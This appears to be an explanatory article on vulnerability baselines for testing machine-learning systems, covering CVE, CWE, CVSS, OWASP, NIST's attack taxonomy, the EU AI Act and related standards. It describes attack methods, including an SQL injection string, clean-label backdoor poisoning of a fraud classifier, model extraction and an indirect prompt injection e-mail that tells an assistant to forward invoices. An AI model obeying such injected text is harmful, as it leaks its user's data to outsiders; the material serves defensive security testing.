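# Standard vulnerability baselines for security testing of machine-learning systems

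## What is a vulnerability baseline, and what does it borrow from software security?

A vulnerability baseline is a shared minimum list of known weaknesses or attacks that a security test should check for. Testers of ordinary software have had such lists since at least 2003. Several organisations now publish similar lists for machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from training data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The main publishers are OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes security lists and testing guides; MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government; and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Much of the content of the machine-learning lists comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Their form and most of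 their vocabulary come from software security.

### One flaw, from type to test

Many databases accept commands in a language called SQL. A shop's website, for example, builds an SQL query from fixed text and whatever the customer typed into the search box. If the program inserts the typed text unchanged, a customer can type SQL that the database will execute, which is called SQL injection.

The reference entry for the flaw, MITRE's *CWE-89*, gives the example of a program that lists the items a logged-in user owns. A user named wiley searches for `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quote mark after "name" ends the search text early, and the rest becomes part of the query's condition:

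`WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'`

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so comparing 'a' with itself makes the whole condition true for every row, and wiley sees everybody's items. On databases that accept several commands at once, a slightly longer string can empty the table.

This example illustrates four terms. A weakness is a recurring type of flaw in design, code, configuration or learned behaviour that can lead to vulnerabilities, in this case building commands from unchecked input. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that an attacker can exploit, such as the search box on this shop's site. The attack is the input wiley typed. The threat model is the stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Here, the attacker might be a customer with an ordinary login who wants other people's records, has never seen the source code and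 has one afternoon to work.

A real case came in May 2026 from Drupal, a free program for running websites. The flaw was in the component that cleans database queries to prevent SQL injection (Drupal, 2026). Anonymous visitors could exploit it, but only on sites that store their data in PostgreSQL, one of several databases Drupal can use. The security firm Searchlight Cyber soon released two working exploits, and its researchers said that neither works on sites with MySQL or SQLite (The Hacker News, 2026). Two sites can therefore run the same faulty release while only one of them is vulnerable.

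A penetration test is an attack that the system's owner has authorised to find out what a real attacker could do. A tester who meets a Drupal site can read its version number, compare it with the public record of affected versions, find out which database the site uses and, if everything matches, try a published exploit. This works for known flaws in widely used products. Code that only one organisation runs has no such public record, so the tester starts from a type of weakness instead. For example, the tester enters a quote mark, and then a string like wiley's, into every field that might reach a database and checks whether the responses change.

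### The catalogues

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of identified vulnerabilities in particular products. Each vulnerability gets one record and one identifier, which is meant to let different parties know they are discussing the same thing, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. Organisations around the world assign the identifiers, each within its own scope. Drupal, for example, wrote the record for its own flaw, CVE-2026-9082. The copy at GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists the affected versions, the type of weakness (CWE-89) and the matching attack pattern. It also includes a later addition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which on 22 May confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw and set 27 May as the date for fixing it. The catalogue depends on continued funding. MITRE runs CVE on a CISA contract that nearly lapsed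 in April 2025 before the agency extended it by 11 months, The Record reported. According to CSO, the programme's board heard in January 2026 that there would be no new funding gap that March.

CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is MITRE's public list of types of weakness. CVE-2026-9082 applies only to Drupal, whereas CWE-89 covers SQL injection in any software. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), and adds life-cycle phases specific to AI products. The entries form a hierarchy, in which CWE-89 sits below a broader class for every kind of database query and above a narrower variant for one Java library. An entry typically gives a definition, the likely consequences, code examples and remedies. The most dependable remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the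 user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. CVE records name the CWE type involved, so anyone can count which types occur most often.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the scorer fills in eight factors, and a formula turns them into a base score. According to the GCVE record for the Drupal flaw, an attack works over the network, has low complexity, needs no account and no action by another user, and does not spread beyond the vulnerable component. The possible harms to confidentiality, integrity and availability are all rated high. The formula gives 3.9 for exploitability and 5.9 for impact, and in this case the base score is their sum, 9.8, which is rated critical.

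The score is a little less exact than it looks. When the patch came out, The Hacker News reported a score of 6.5 from the CVE website for the same flaw. The code had not changed in between, so the difference most likely comes from how people filled in the factors. The base score also does not account for how many sites are exposed. Drupal (2026) initially rated the flaw 20 out of 25 on its own scale, taking into account that vulnerable set-ups were uncommon and that exploitation was still theoretical. The project revised the rating two days later because exploit attempts had begun.

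The OWASP Top 10 is the best-known short list in web security. Its entries are broad categories of risk. In the eighth edition, published in 2025, they cover 248 CWE types, with up to 40 in each category. Broken Access Control comes first and Injection fifth. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) describes how the project chose the categories. Testing firms and other contributors submitted results for more than 2.8 million applications, and the project calculated the share of applications with at least one instance of each weakness. An application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four, because automated tools report every instance while human testers tend to record a repeated flaw once. For exploitability and impact, the project averaged the CVSS scores of the CVE records under each CWE type. It chose eight categories from these data and two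 from a survey of practitioners, because the data only include weaknesses that testers already know how to find, and largely those they can find automatically. Software supply chain failures, a top concern in the survey, have the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average exploit and impact scores.

A list made this way is a poor test plan. OWASP itself calls the Top 10 "primarily an awareness document" and, for anyone who wants to use it as a testing standard, "the bare minimum". Some categories are hard to test. For example, to learn whether a company's logging and monitoring work, a tester has to interview staff and ask for examples of past incident responses. OWASP also discourages any claim to cover the whole Top 10, "because it's simply untrue". *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by NVISO, a security firm that sells penetration tests, similarly calls it ill-advised to ask for a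 test "according to the Top 10", because the categories have grown broader and less concrete with each edition.

For testing, OWASP publishes the *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, a list of requirements that a tester can check one at a time and a customer can write into a contract. Requirement 1.2.5 of version 5.0.0, for instance, is to verify that the application protects against injected operating-system commands. The project recommends citing the version along with the requirement number, because numbers may change between versions. The ASVS is much longer than the Top 10. The older version 4.0.3 had 286 requirements, according to OWASP's *ASVS requirements*.

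### What an attacker can reach in a machine-learning system

Two invented systems serve as examples. One is a bank's fraud classifier, a model that approves or refuses each card payment. The bank retrains it every month on recent payments. The other is a mail assistant, a language model that reads a worker's e-mail, answers questions about it and can send messages from the worker's account. The worker's employer rents the model from a supplier. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls systems like the classifier predictive AI and systems like the assistant generative AI.

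| Part | Fraud classifier | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past payments, which staff label as fraud or honest after customers complain | Web text and sample conversations from the supplier |
| Training process | The bank's retraining code and the outside libraries it uses | The supplier's training runs, out of the employer's sight |
| Model file | Parameters on the bank's server | Parameters on the supplier's server |
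| Inputs | Amount, merchant, time and place of each payment | The worker's requests and the text of every incoming e-mail |
| Outputs | Approve or refuse | Summaries, answers and drafts |
| Connected tools | The payment system that carries out the decision | Mailbox search and the power to send |

Few attackers can reach every row. A card thief has no access to the bank's servers, but chooses the inputs and learns only whether each payment went through. The thief's payments may also end up in next month's training data, though bank staff decide how to label them. An outsider attacking the mail assistant needs only the worker's address, because anything sent there becomes an input.

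Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive systems by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may control the training data, its labels, the model, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or may have only query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it when they want to know how a system holds up in the worst case.

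Both examples also contain web pages, databases and user accounts, so SQL injection is still possible in either. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to the existing software catalogues and cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. A tester who used only their taxonomy could miss an open database next to the model.

### Five families of attack

In evasion, the attacker changes an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a thief with stolen card details might split a large purchase into smaller ones, at shops like those the cardholder uses, until the fraud classifier approves them.

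Poisoning means tampering with training data or model parameters to change what the model learns. A gang could make months of harmless payments through one obscure merchant, so that the retrained fraud classifier learns to treat that merchant as a sign that a payment is legitimate. The gang could then run stolen cards through the same merchant.

Model extraction means copying a model's function or parameters by querying it. Someone who records the classifier's decisions on enough payments can train a substitute and then search for evasions on it without alerting the bank.

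Membership inference is finding out whether a given record was in the training data. Models often respond more confidently to records from their training set, and that difference could reveal that a certain person had an account at the bank.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer did not intend. For example, an outsider might send a worker an e-mail that tells the worker's AI assistant to forward recent invoices to another address, and the assistant may do so.

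Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in more than name, since in both cases the system treats somebody's data as a command. But the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A parameterised query keeps command and data separate by construction, whereas a language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's e-mail as one sequence of text. The other families are hard to remedy too. Vassilev and colleagues note that no security proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work in practice, so a new attack technique may defeat them. The Drupal project could ship a patch and name the safe versions, but the supplier of the mail assistant can usually say only that its model now resists the attacks somebody has tried.

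### Three kinds of list called a baseline

People use "baseline" for lists of weaknesses, lists of attacks and lists of required controls, and SQL injection appears in all three. In a list of weaknesses, such as CWE, it is a type of flaw to look for. In a list of attacks, it is something to do to the system. The CVE record for the Drupal flaw, for example, cites CAPEC-66, the entry for SQL injection in a catalogue of attack patterns. NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS, MITRE's knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques against AI systems, are also lists of attacks. A list of required controls instead gives the defence to confirm. Under OWASP's *5.10 SQL Injection*, from an older edition of the verification standard, the tester verifies that prepared statements or parameterised queries protect all database queries.

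Testers using the three kinds of list can reach different conclusions about the same system. If the bank wants to know whether its fraud classifier is safe from evasion, a tester with a list of weaknesses looks for small changes to a payment that flip the decision, whether or not a thief could make them. A tester with a list of attacks tries to get fraudulent payments through, as a thief would, in a set number of attempts and reports how many succeeded. A tester with a list of controls may only confirm that the bank blocks a card after several refusals in a row. The bank could have that control and still lose money to a patient thief with many cards. An attack that fails within a hundred attempts might also succeed within ten thousand. Only the lists of weaknesses and attacks are vulnerability baselines in the strict sense, but contracts and regulations often require controls, so a claim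 that a system "meets the baseline" means little unless the reader knows which kind of list was used.

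## Why do people want a common list, and who now requires one?

A company can test a machine-learning system without a shared list by hiring people who know the research to attack it. A common list is mainly meant to help companies that cannot do this, and everyone who later has to interpret the results. Since 2024, lawmakers and standards bodies have also taken up the idea, but none of the main rules they have finished so far requires testing against a list of named attacks.

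### Four uses for a list

A penetration tester who has spent ten years on websites will probably find the open database next to a bank's fraud classifier, but may never have heard of poisoning and so would not think to ask who labels the payments used in the monthly retraining. A list is an easy way to close that gap. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström, Lambert and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft study based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that only five had a working knowledge of the subject. One interviewee called traditional software attacks a "known unknown" and attacks on the organisation's own models an "unknown unknown". A list can make attacks on models a known unknown too. It helps a newcomer more with planning a test than with running it, because it does not teach anyone to carry out a poisoning attack.

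Buyers, such as the employer who rents the mail assistant, cannot look at the supplier's training data and can only ask questions. A supplier can easily say yes when asked whether its product is secure, but it would struggle to say which of these attacks it has tried on the current version, and how often each succeeded, without having done the work. Of the 28 organisations, ten relied on machine learning rented as a service and 16 built their models with ready-made frameworks such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. Many of their security analysts assumed that the frameworks were already hardened against adversarial attacks, perhaps because large companies publish them, and one respondent expected the service provider to supply robust algorithms. If every party expects its supplier to have run the tests, they may well not have been run at all.

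Security test reports need shared names for attacks, but the standards bodies do not yet agree on them. In ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, data poisoning (tampering with training data) is one type of "adversarial attack". In a draft from two other European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), "adversarial attacks" share a heading with model evasion, and poisoning is covered under separate headings. So if a supplier reports that a model "passed adversarial testing", the tests may or may not have included poisoning. Kumar and colleagues ask researchers to register machine-learning flaws in a trackable catalogue like CVE.

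The last use of a common list is to spare testers from rediscovering published attacks. Kumar and colleagues proposed a curated repository of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques used against ordinary computer networks. An ATT&CK entry describes a technique, names groups known to use it and gives ways to detect it. Researchers would register each new attack on machine learning there, and security analysts would see it alongside attacks on ordinary networks. The paper also mentions Sigma, a common format for detection rules, which lets many organisations use a rule that one analyst wrote.

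This argument is weaker for machine learning than for ordinary software. The string that wiley typed into the shop's search box works unchanged on any site with the same flaw, but a payment that gets past one bank's classifier might not get past another's, because the banks trained them on different data. A list can reliably pass on only the method, which somebody still has to adapt to each system.

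The four uses also call for somewhat different lists. A tester wants every new attack added as soon as it appears, while a buyer comparing three suppliers wants a short list that stays the same until all three have answered.

### What practitioners have told researchers

The 2020 survey by Kumar and colleagues is the usual evidence that industry was unprepared, but it gives two versions of its main figure. In the introduction, they write that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and were looking for guidance. In the results, the figure is 22 out of 25, because three government bodies did not give a satisfactory answer. The larger figure apparently counts those three as unprepared. In both versions, only three organisations said that they secured their systems. The interviews suggest that most organisations also did not know what to do,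 which is a slightly different problem from lacking tools.

The researchers talked to a developer and a security specialist (sometimes the same person) at each organisation. The sample was small and not typical. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees and none were start-ups, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. Organisations like these have more reason than most to care about security, so the average company of 2020 may well have been worse prepared.

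Kumar and colleagues also showed each organisation a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect it most:

| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing (extraction) | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing private data from a model's outputs) | 4 |
| Backdoored models (models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
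| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 |
| The other five, including attacks on the supply chain and on software dependencies | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so at least one figure is wrong. Each organisation could pick only one attack, so those that got no votes, such as attacks on the supply chain, may still have worried some of them. The paper suggests that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended after a poisoning attack. Prompt injection was not among the options, so the ranking is out of date for a company that now runs something like the mail assistant.

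One finding weakens the case for a list. All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. A security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing e-mails and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". That was a reasonable position if the attacks were rare. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a questionnaire study of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common in practice than other security incidents, but still recommended monitoring them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that attacks on these systems happen significantly more often than many practitioners realise. Both can be true, because an organisation that cannot detect poisoning will not report it, and in 2020 most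 security engineers could not detect attacks on their models.

The 2025 paper draws on several earlier studies, which generally found that practitioners had little awareness of the risks. Even those who know about them struggle to judge how secure their own models are, and a significant reason is that universities teach so little of the subject. Most research on attacks deals with evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, much as they did in 2020. A list compiled only from research papers would therefore cover evasion most thoroughly, although its users worry about it less.

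The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), was inspired by the work of Kumar and colleagues. It interviewed industry professionals and compared their concerns with their backgrounds in security, machine learning and privacy. Its hypotheses included that background affects how much people worry, that practitioners teach themselves through capture-the-flag contests (hacking exercises with a planted target), and that time, money and ethics affect whether companies adopt security practices. It also tested whether current company policies already follow good practice for these threats, which researchers still considered an open question six years after the first survey.

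### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Many of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle.

Paragraph 5 of the article deals with attackers. High-risk systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and the security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, in the text that DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, reproduces. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes the sentence that follows, which requires measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five things:

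- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means manipulating pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

This paragraph of the Act requires controls and lists attacks, but it does not mention testing. A provider will have to try some attacks to find out whether its measures work, and the paragraph does not specify which ones, how many attempts to make or what success rate would be too high. The words "where appropriate" come before the list, so a provider can argue that one of the five items does not apply. The list does not name prompt injection, though it could count as evasion, since the Act's wording covers inputs designed to make the model err. The last item, model flaws, is not an attack and is broad enough to cover almost anything.

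The article treats robustness and cybersecurity together, so the two kinds of test are easy to confuse. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes in a model's output caused by an adversary from those with natural causes, such as a shift in the data the model receives. A company that tests its recruitment model on badly scanned CVs learns something about robustness, but hardly anything about how the model handles a CV worded to fool it.

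None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which it published on 24 July and which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027. This group includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to allow the technical standards to be ready before companies must comply.

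### The draft standard behind Article 15(5)

The CEN-CENELEC draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to fill in the details of Article 15(5). Companies will be free to meet the law in other ways, but once the European Commission has accepted a standard, companies that follow it are normally presumed to comply. Many providers will probably treat it as mandatory.

This draft comes closer than any other document discussed here to requiring tests against named attacks. One chapter covers the Act's five items in turn, with measures under each of its five verbs, and then covers threats to generative AI. The next chapter, on "verification and testing requirements", has separate clauses for poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team exercises, in which testers combine attacks as a real adversary might. The adversarial clause covers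 how to identify the relevant attacks, how to design the test and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. This suggests that the provider will choose the particular attacks within families set by the standard. The draft also includes a clause on acceptance criteria and defines both direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the instructions, and indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in material the system reads, such as the stranger's e-mail to the mail assistant.

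The CEN-CENELEC draft allows a provider to use another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, and to justify it in the technical documentation. Its introduction states that protection against all possible attacks cannot be guaranteed. Like NIST's taxonomy of attacks, the draft leaves conventional security to other documents.

The national standards bodies received the draft for comment in May 2026, and Germany's public enquiry ran until 15 July, according to DIN (2026), the German standards institute. Normally a formal vote would follow. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional decision that lets AI standards skip that vote if the enquiry goes well, with any comments left for the next version. This saves time, but the first edition could contain mistakes that reviewers have already pointed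 out.

### ETSI, ISO and NIST

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, was the first to finish, adopting its baseline standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Its 13 principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models, and each contains provisions that use "shall" for requirements or "should" for recommendations. Companies can adopt the standard voluntarily, or a customer can require it by contract.

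The choice between the two words matters for testing. Developers "shall" ensure that everything they release has been tested as part of a security assessment, and organisations that deploy a system "shall" test it before it goes live. Neither provision names an attack. A provision on threat modelling does name data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, but it uses "should". ETSI also recommends, but does not require, independent testers and new tests after a major update. The bank could therefore satisfy the testing requirements with a test of its own design that left out poisoning. The standard requires controls, a risk assessment and some testing, but no test against named attacks.

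The standard does give buyers something to ask for. An organisation that works with an outside provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" ensure that the provider follows the same standard. The employer with the rented mail assistant could ask the supplier for its record on each provision and for the test findings, which ETSI recommends that developers share.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 came out on 14 October 2026. Its stated aim is to help organisations understand the consequences of security threats to AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, 2026). It is guidance, so it sets no requirements to pass or fail and does not oblige anyone to test. IsecT's guide for security managers, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, including poisoning, evasion,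 membership inference, model stealing and prompt injection. Each gets about a page covering the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex shows which attacks belong to which stage of a system's life and which parts they affect. For a tester without machine-learning training, the standard is probably more useful than either European document.

In the United States, NIST is working on control overlays. An overlay is a selection from NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, adapted to one kind of system. The latest text is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) issued in January. One of its two examples is model-based screening of job applicants. To build the overlay, NIST matches the attacks in its own taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls that an organisation should already have and tailors the rest. Each control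 lists the identifiers of the attacks it is relevant to, so that readers can see why it is required.

Most of the outline consists of controls, such as limiting who and what can reach the model. A few entries are closer to tests. Under one, a model should not go into use until it meets quality metrics, which can serve as "benchmarks for resilience against known attack types", but the organisation sets these metrics itself. Under another, developers should reuse what they have learned about threats from earlier deployments, which turns the argument about saving work into a control. NIST lists penetration testing among the further controls it proposes to include, but the outline does not prescribe a fixed set of attacks for the tester to run.

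NIST planned to publish a full draft by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, its newest text was still the January outline. The update renamed the overlays *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a September executive order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". They still cover ordinary systems, including assistants and agents built on language models. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST describes them as a starting point from which organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

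### Does a required list become a checkbox exercise?

The obvious worry is that companies will do only what the list requires. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, already turns the law into yes/no items. One item is whether the company has completed and recorded reports of robustness tests. A company can truthfully answer yes even if the results were bad, the tests used an old version of the model, or the testers tried one published attack ten times and gave up. Most of the rules above would not prevent this, because they let the company choose the attacks or the pass mark.

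A list could even make testing worse. Suppose the bank used to pay a skilled team to spend three weeks attacking its classifier by any means it could think of. If regulators and customers now accept a two-day run through a standard list, the bank may switch to that because it is cheaper. Nobody would then try the attacks that the list leaves out.

The reply is that most companies had no skilled team to cut. In 2020, 22 of the 25 organisations that answered did not secure their machine-learning systems at all. Their alternative to a mediocre test was no test. Even a failed attack can be informative. Kumar and colleagues recommend that organisations run the attacks they consider harmful and check that each one leaves a trace in the logs. A bank that tries this with a slow poisoning attack may learn that it keeps no record of who changed which label.

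Ordinary software offers some indirect evidence. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a one-line error in Microsoft's web server. The following January the company stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. That work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices for its engineers. Reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database server, according to Kumar and colleagues, who were Microsoft employees. Much else changed between those releases, and the practices go well beyond a list of known flaws, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a list alone would achieve. They do suggest that required security routines can do more than produce paperwork.

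The answer therefore depends on what a company would have done otherwise, and the 2020 survey suggests that most would have done very little. The risk to companies that already test well is real but easier to manage, because a rule can require open-ended testing in addition to the list. The CEN-CENELEC draft does this with its separate clause on red-team testing. A buyer who accepts a list-based test as sufficient is still guessing how much a fixed list misses.

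## How does an attack in a research paper become an entry on a list?

Most entries on the machine-learning lists started as an experiment on one model. A researcher gets an attack to work and publishes it, along with what the attacker could see and change. Other researchers repeat it on different models. The list's compilers then group similar attacks into a class and give it a name and usually a number. Some detail is lost at each step, so a tester may get little more than a title.

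Evasion attacks began in research papers and are now entries on lists. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers showed in 2004 that simple spam filters could be evaded, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method for fooling other models, including neural networks. Both groups assumed an attacker who could inspect the whole model. Hundreds of variations followed, covering other kinds of data and weaker attackers. NIST's taxonomy now lists the class as "Evasion" (NISTAML.022), and the first entry on OWASP's 2023 machine-learning list is "Input Manipulation Attack".

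### Three axes from 2006

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, an early attempt to sort these attacks, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley (2006) used the example of a program that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. They described every attack on such a program by three properties.

Influence describes whether an attack affects training. A causative attack changes what the model learns through its training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the model already makes. Specificity ranges from attacks that target one particular input to attacks for which any mistake will do. The security violation is either a loss of integrity, when the model accepts harmful inputs as normal, or a loss of availability, when it accepts harmful inputs and rejects normal ones so often that nobody can use it.

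Applied to the bank's fraud classifier, the axes give this table:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Teach the model to accept payments through one merchant | Teach it to refuse one shop's honest customers |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Teach it to accept some kind of fraud, whichever is easiest | Teach it so many errors that the bank switches it off |
| Exploratory, targeted | Find a way to get one particular purchase approved | Find honest payments at one shop that it wrongly refuses |
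| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any fraudulent payment that it approves | |

Barreno and colleagues left the last cell of their table empty too. Such a table is mainly useful for suggesting attacks that a tester would not have thought of. A bank thinks of fraud as stolen money, so its tester might well skip the right-hand column, but a gang that got the classifier switched off for a weekend could steal a great deal.

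The axes also leave out membership inference, because privacy is not among the violations, though later versions of the scheme added privacy. The attacker's knowledge is not an axis either. Barreno and colleagues assumed, as is standard in security, that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the system uses. They noted that an attacker who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes to find the model's decision boundary, while one who knows nothing about the boundary may need a number proportional to the size of the input space.

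The paper's warning about models that keep learning from new data applies directly to the bank. An attacker has a chance to influence each update, and a gradual attack may be hard to detect. The paper suggests keeping a test set of known intrusions and close variants. If the model misses an unusually large number of them after retraining, somebody may have tampered with the data. The paper describes its defences as speculative, but a bank could run this check every month at little cost.

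### A taxonomy made from other taxonomies

By 2019 there were many such schemes. Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) divided failures into intentional ones, which an attacker causes, and unintentional ones, such as a model making errors on data unlike its training data. In October 2019 NIST published *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft meant to merge the academic schemes. Four of its five authors worked for MITRE.

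The draft's themes and terms are those that seemed most common in more than a dozen survey papers found by keyword search. Its five primary sources all dated from 2018, and the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues was among the additional ones. This method is sensible for settling vocabulary, but it has an obvious weakness as a way to choose what to test for, which is partly acknowledged in the draft. The surveys overlap a good deal and often cite the same papers, so an attack that appears in all five primary sources may rest on a handful of original experiments. Its popularity among researchers is also no evidence that any criminal has tried it.

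The draft sorted attacks by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge. The techniques fall into two phases. During training, the attacker can get hold of the data or carry out poisoning, for example by adding records, changing labels or corrupting the learning algorithm. Once the model is in use, the attacker can try evasion or an "oracle" attack, which involves querying the model to learn about it or its data. Extraction and membership inference are both oracle attacks. Barreno's causative and exploratory attacks are still recognisable in these two phases, under plainer names.

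Tabassi and colleagues also made consequences a separate dimension, where other authors had treated them as part of the attacker's intent. They did so because the outcome also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted. A gang might try to get one merchant trusted and instead make the classifier so erratic that the bank notices. Tabassi and colleagues did not estimate how likely any attack was or how much damage it would do.

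NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with the first version of the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues updated in 2025.

### How NIST's current taxonomy works

The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative AI), the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, it lists two stages, training and deployment, and three goals. Two of the goals, availability and integrity, are much the same as in 2006. The third, privacy, covers leaks about the model as well as the training data, so it includes extraction. For generative systems, the edition adds a fourth goal, misuse, which covers attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

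Attack classes differ mainly in the capabilities they require. The gang from the first section makes months of harmless payments through an obscure merchant and later runs stolen cards through it. The harmless payments add records to the training data, so this is a poisoning attack. The gang wants the classifier to approve fraud, which is an integrity violation. The merchant has to appear both in the training data and in the later stolen payments, which makes it the trigger of a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only class in the literature that needs control of both training data and inputs. Bank staff label the harmless payments, correctly, as honest, so the attack is a "clean-label backdoor", NISTAML.021.

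The same reasoning places two of the other examples:

| Attack on the fraud classifier | Stage | Goal | What the attacker needs | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang builds up a merchant's reputation, then uses it | Training and deployment | Integrity | To add payments to the training data and choose later ones | Clean-label backdoor (.021) |
| A thief reshapes a payment until it goes through | Deployment | Integrity | To choose payments and see the decision | Black-box evasion (.025) |
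| A snoop finds out whether someone's records were in the training data | Deployment | Privacy | To submit queries and see the answers | Membership inference (.033) |

This precision matters to a tester because a common check for poisoned data looks for wrong labels, and it would find nothing wrong with the gang's payments. If the report lists only "tested for poisoning", the bank can't tell whether anybody tried the version with correct labels.

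A tester can also use the scheme to rule out attacks. Model poisoning requires changing the model's parameters, so a test against outsiders who cannot do that may omit it. This only works if the threat model is right. If the bank downloads part of its model from a public website, an outsider may be able to change the parameters in that part.

The taxonomy's index contains 23 distinct attack numbers, 15 of them for predictive systems. The numbering is somewhat inconsistent. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain, whereas prompt injection has a single number that appears under four goals. The number of entries a test covered therefore depends on which of these conventions the person counting follows.

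Like the 2019 draft, the taxonomy is based mainly on a review of the literature. Its authors also drew on conversations with experts and their own research, and they aimed to include the most widely studied attacks that currently work. They counted more than 11,000 papers posted online between 2021 and July 2024 and say they do not cover them all.

### What "input manipulation" leaves out

In a research paper, evasion is usually an optimisation problem. Let x be an input, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves:

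maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the budget, the largest change allowed. One norm measures the largest change to any single feature, another measures the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and a third counts how many features changed. With full access to the model, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each feature. The simplest method takes one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and brings the input back within the budget after each one.

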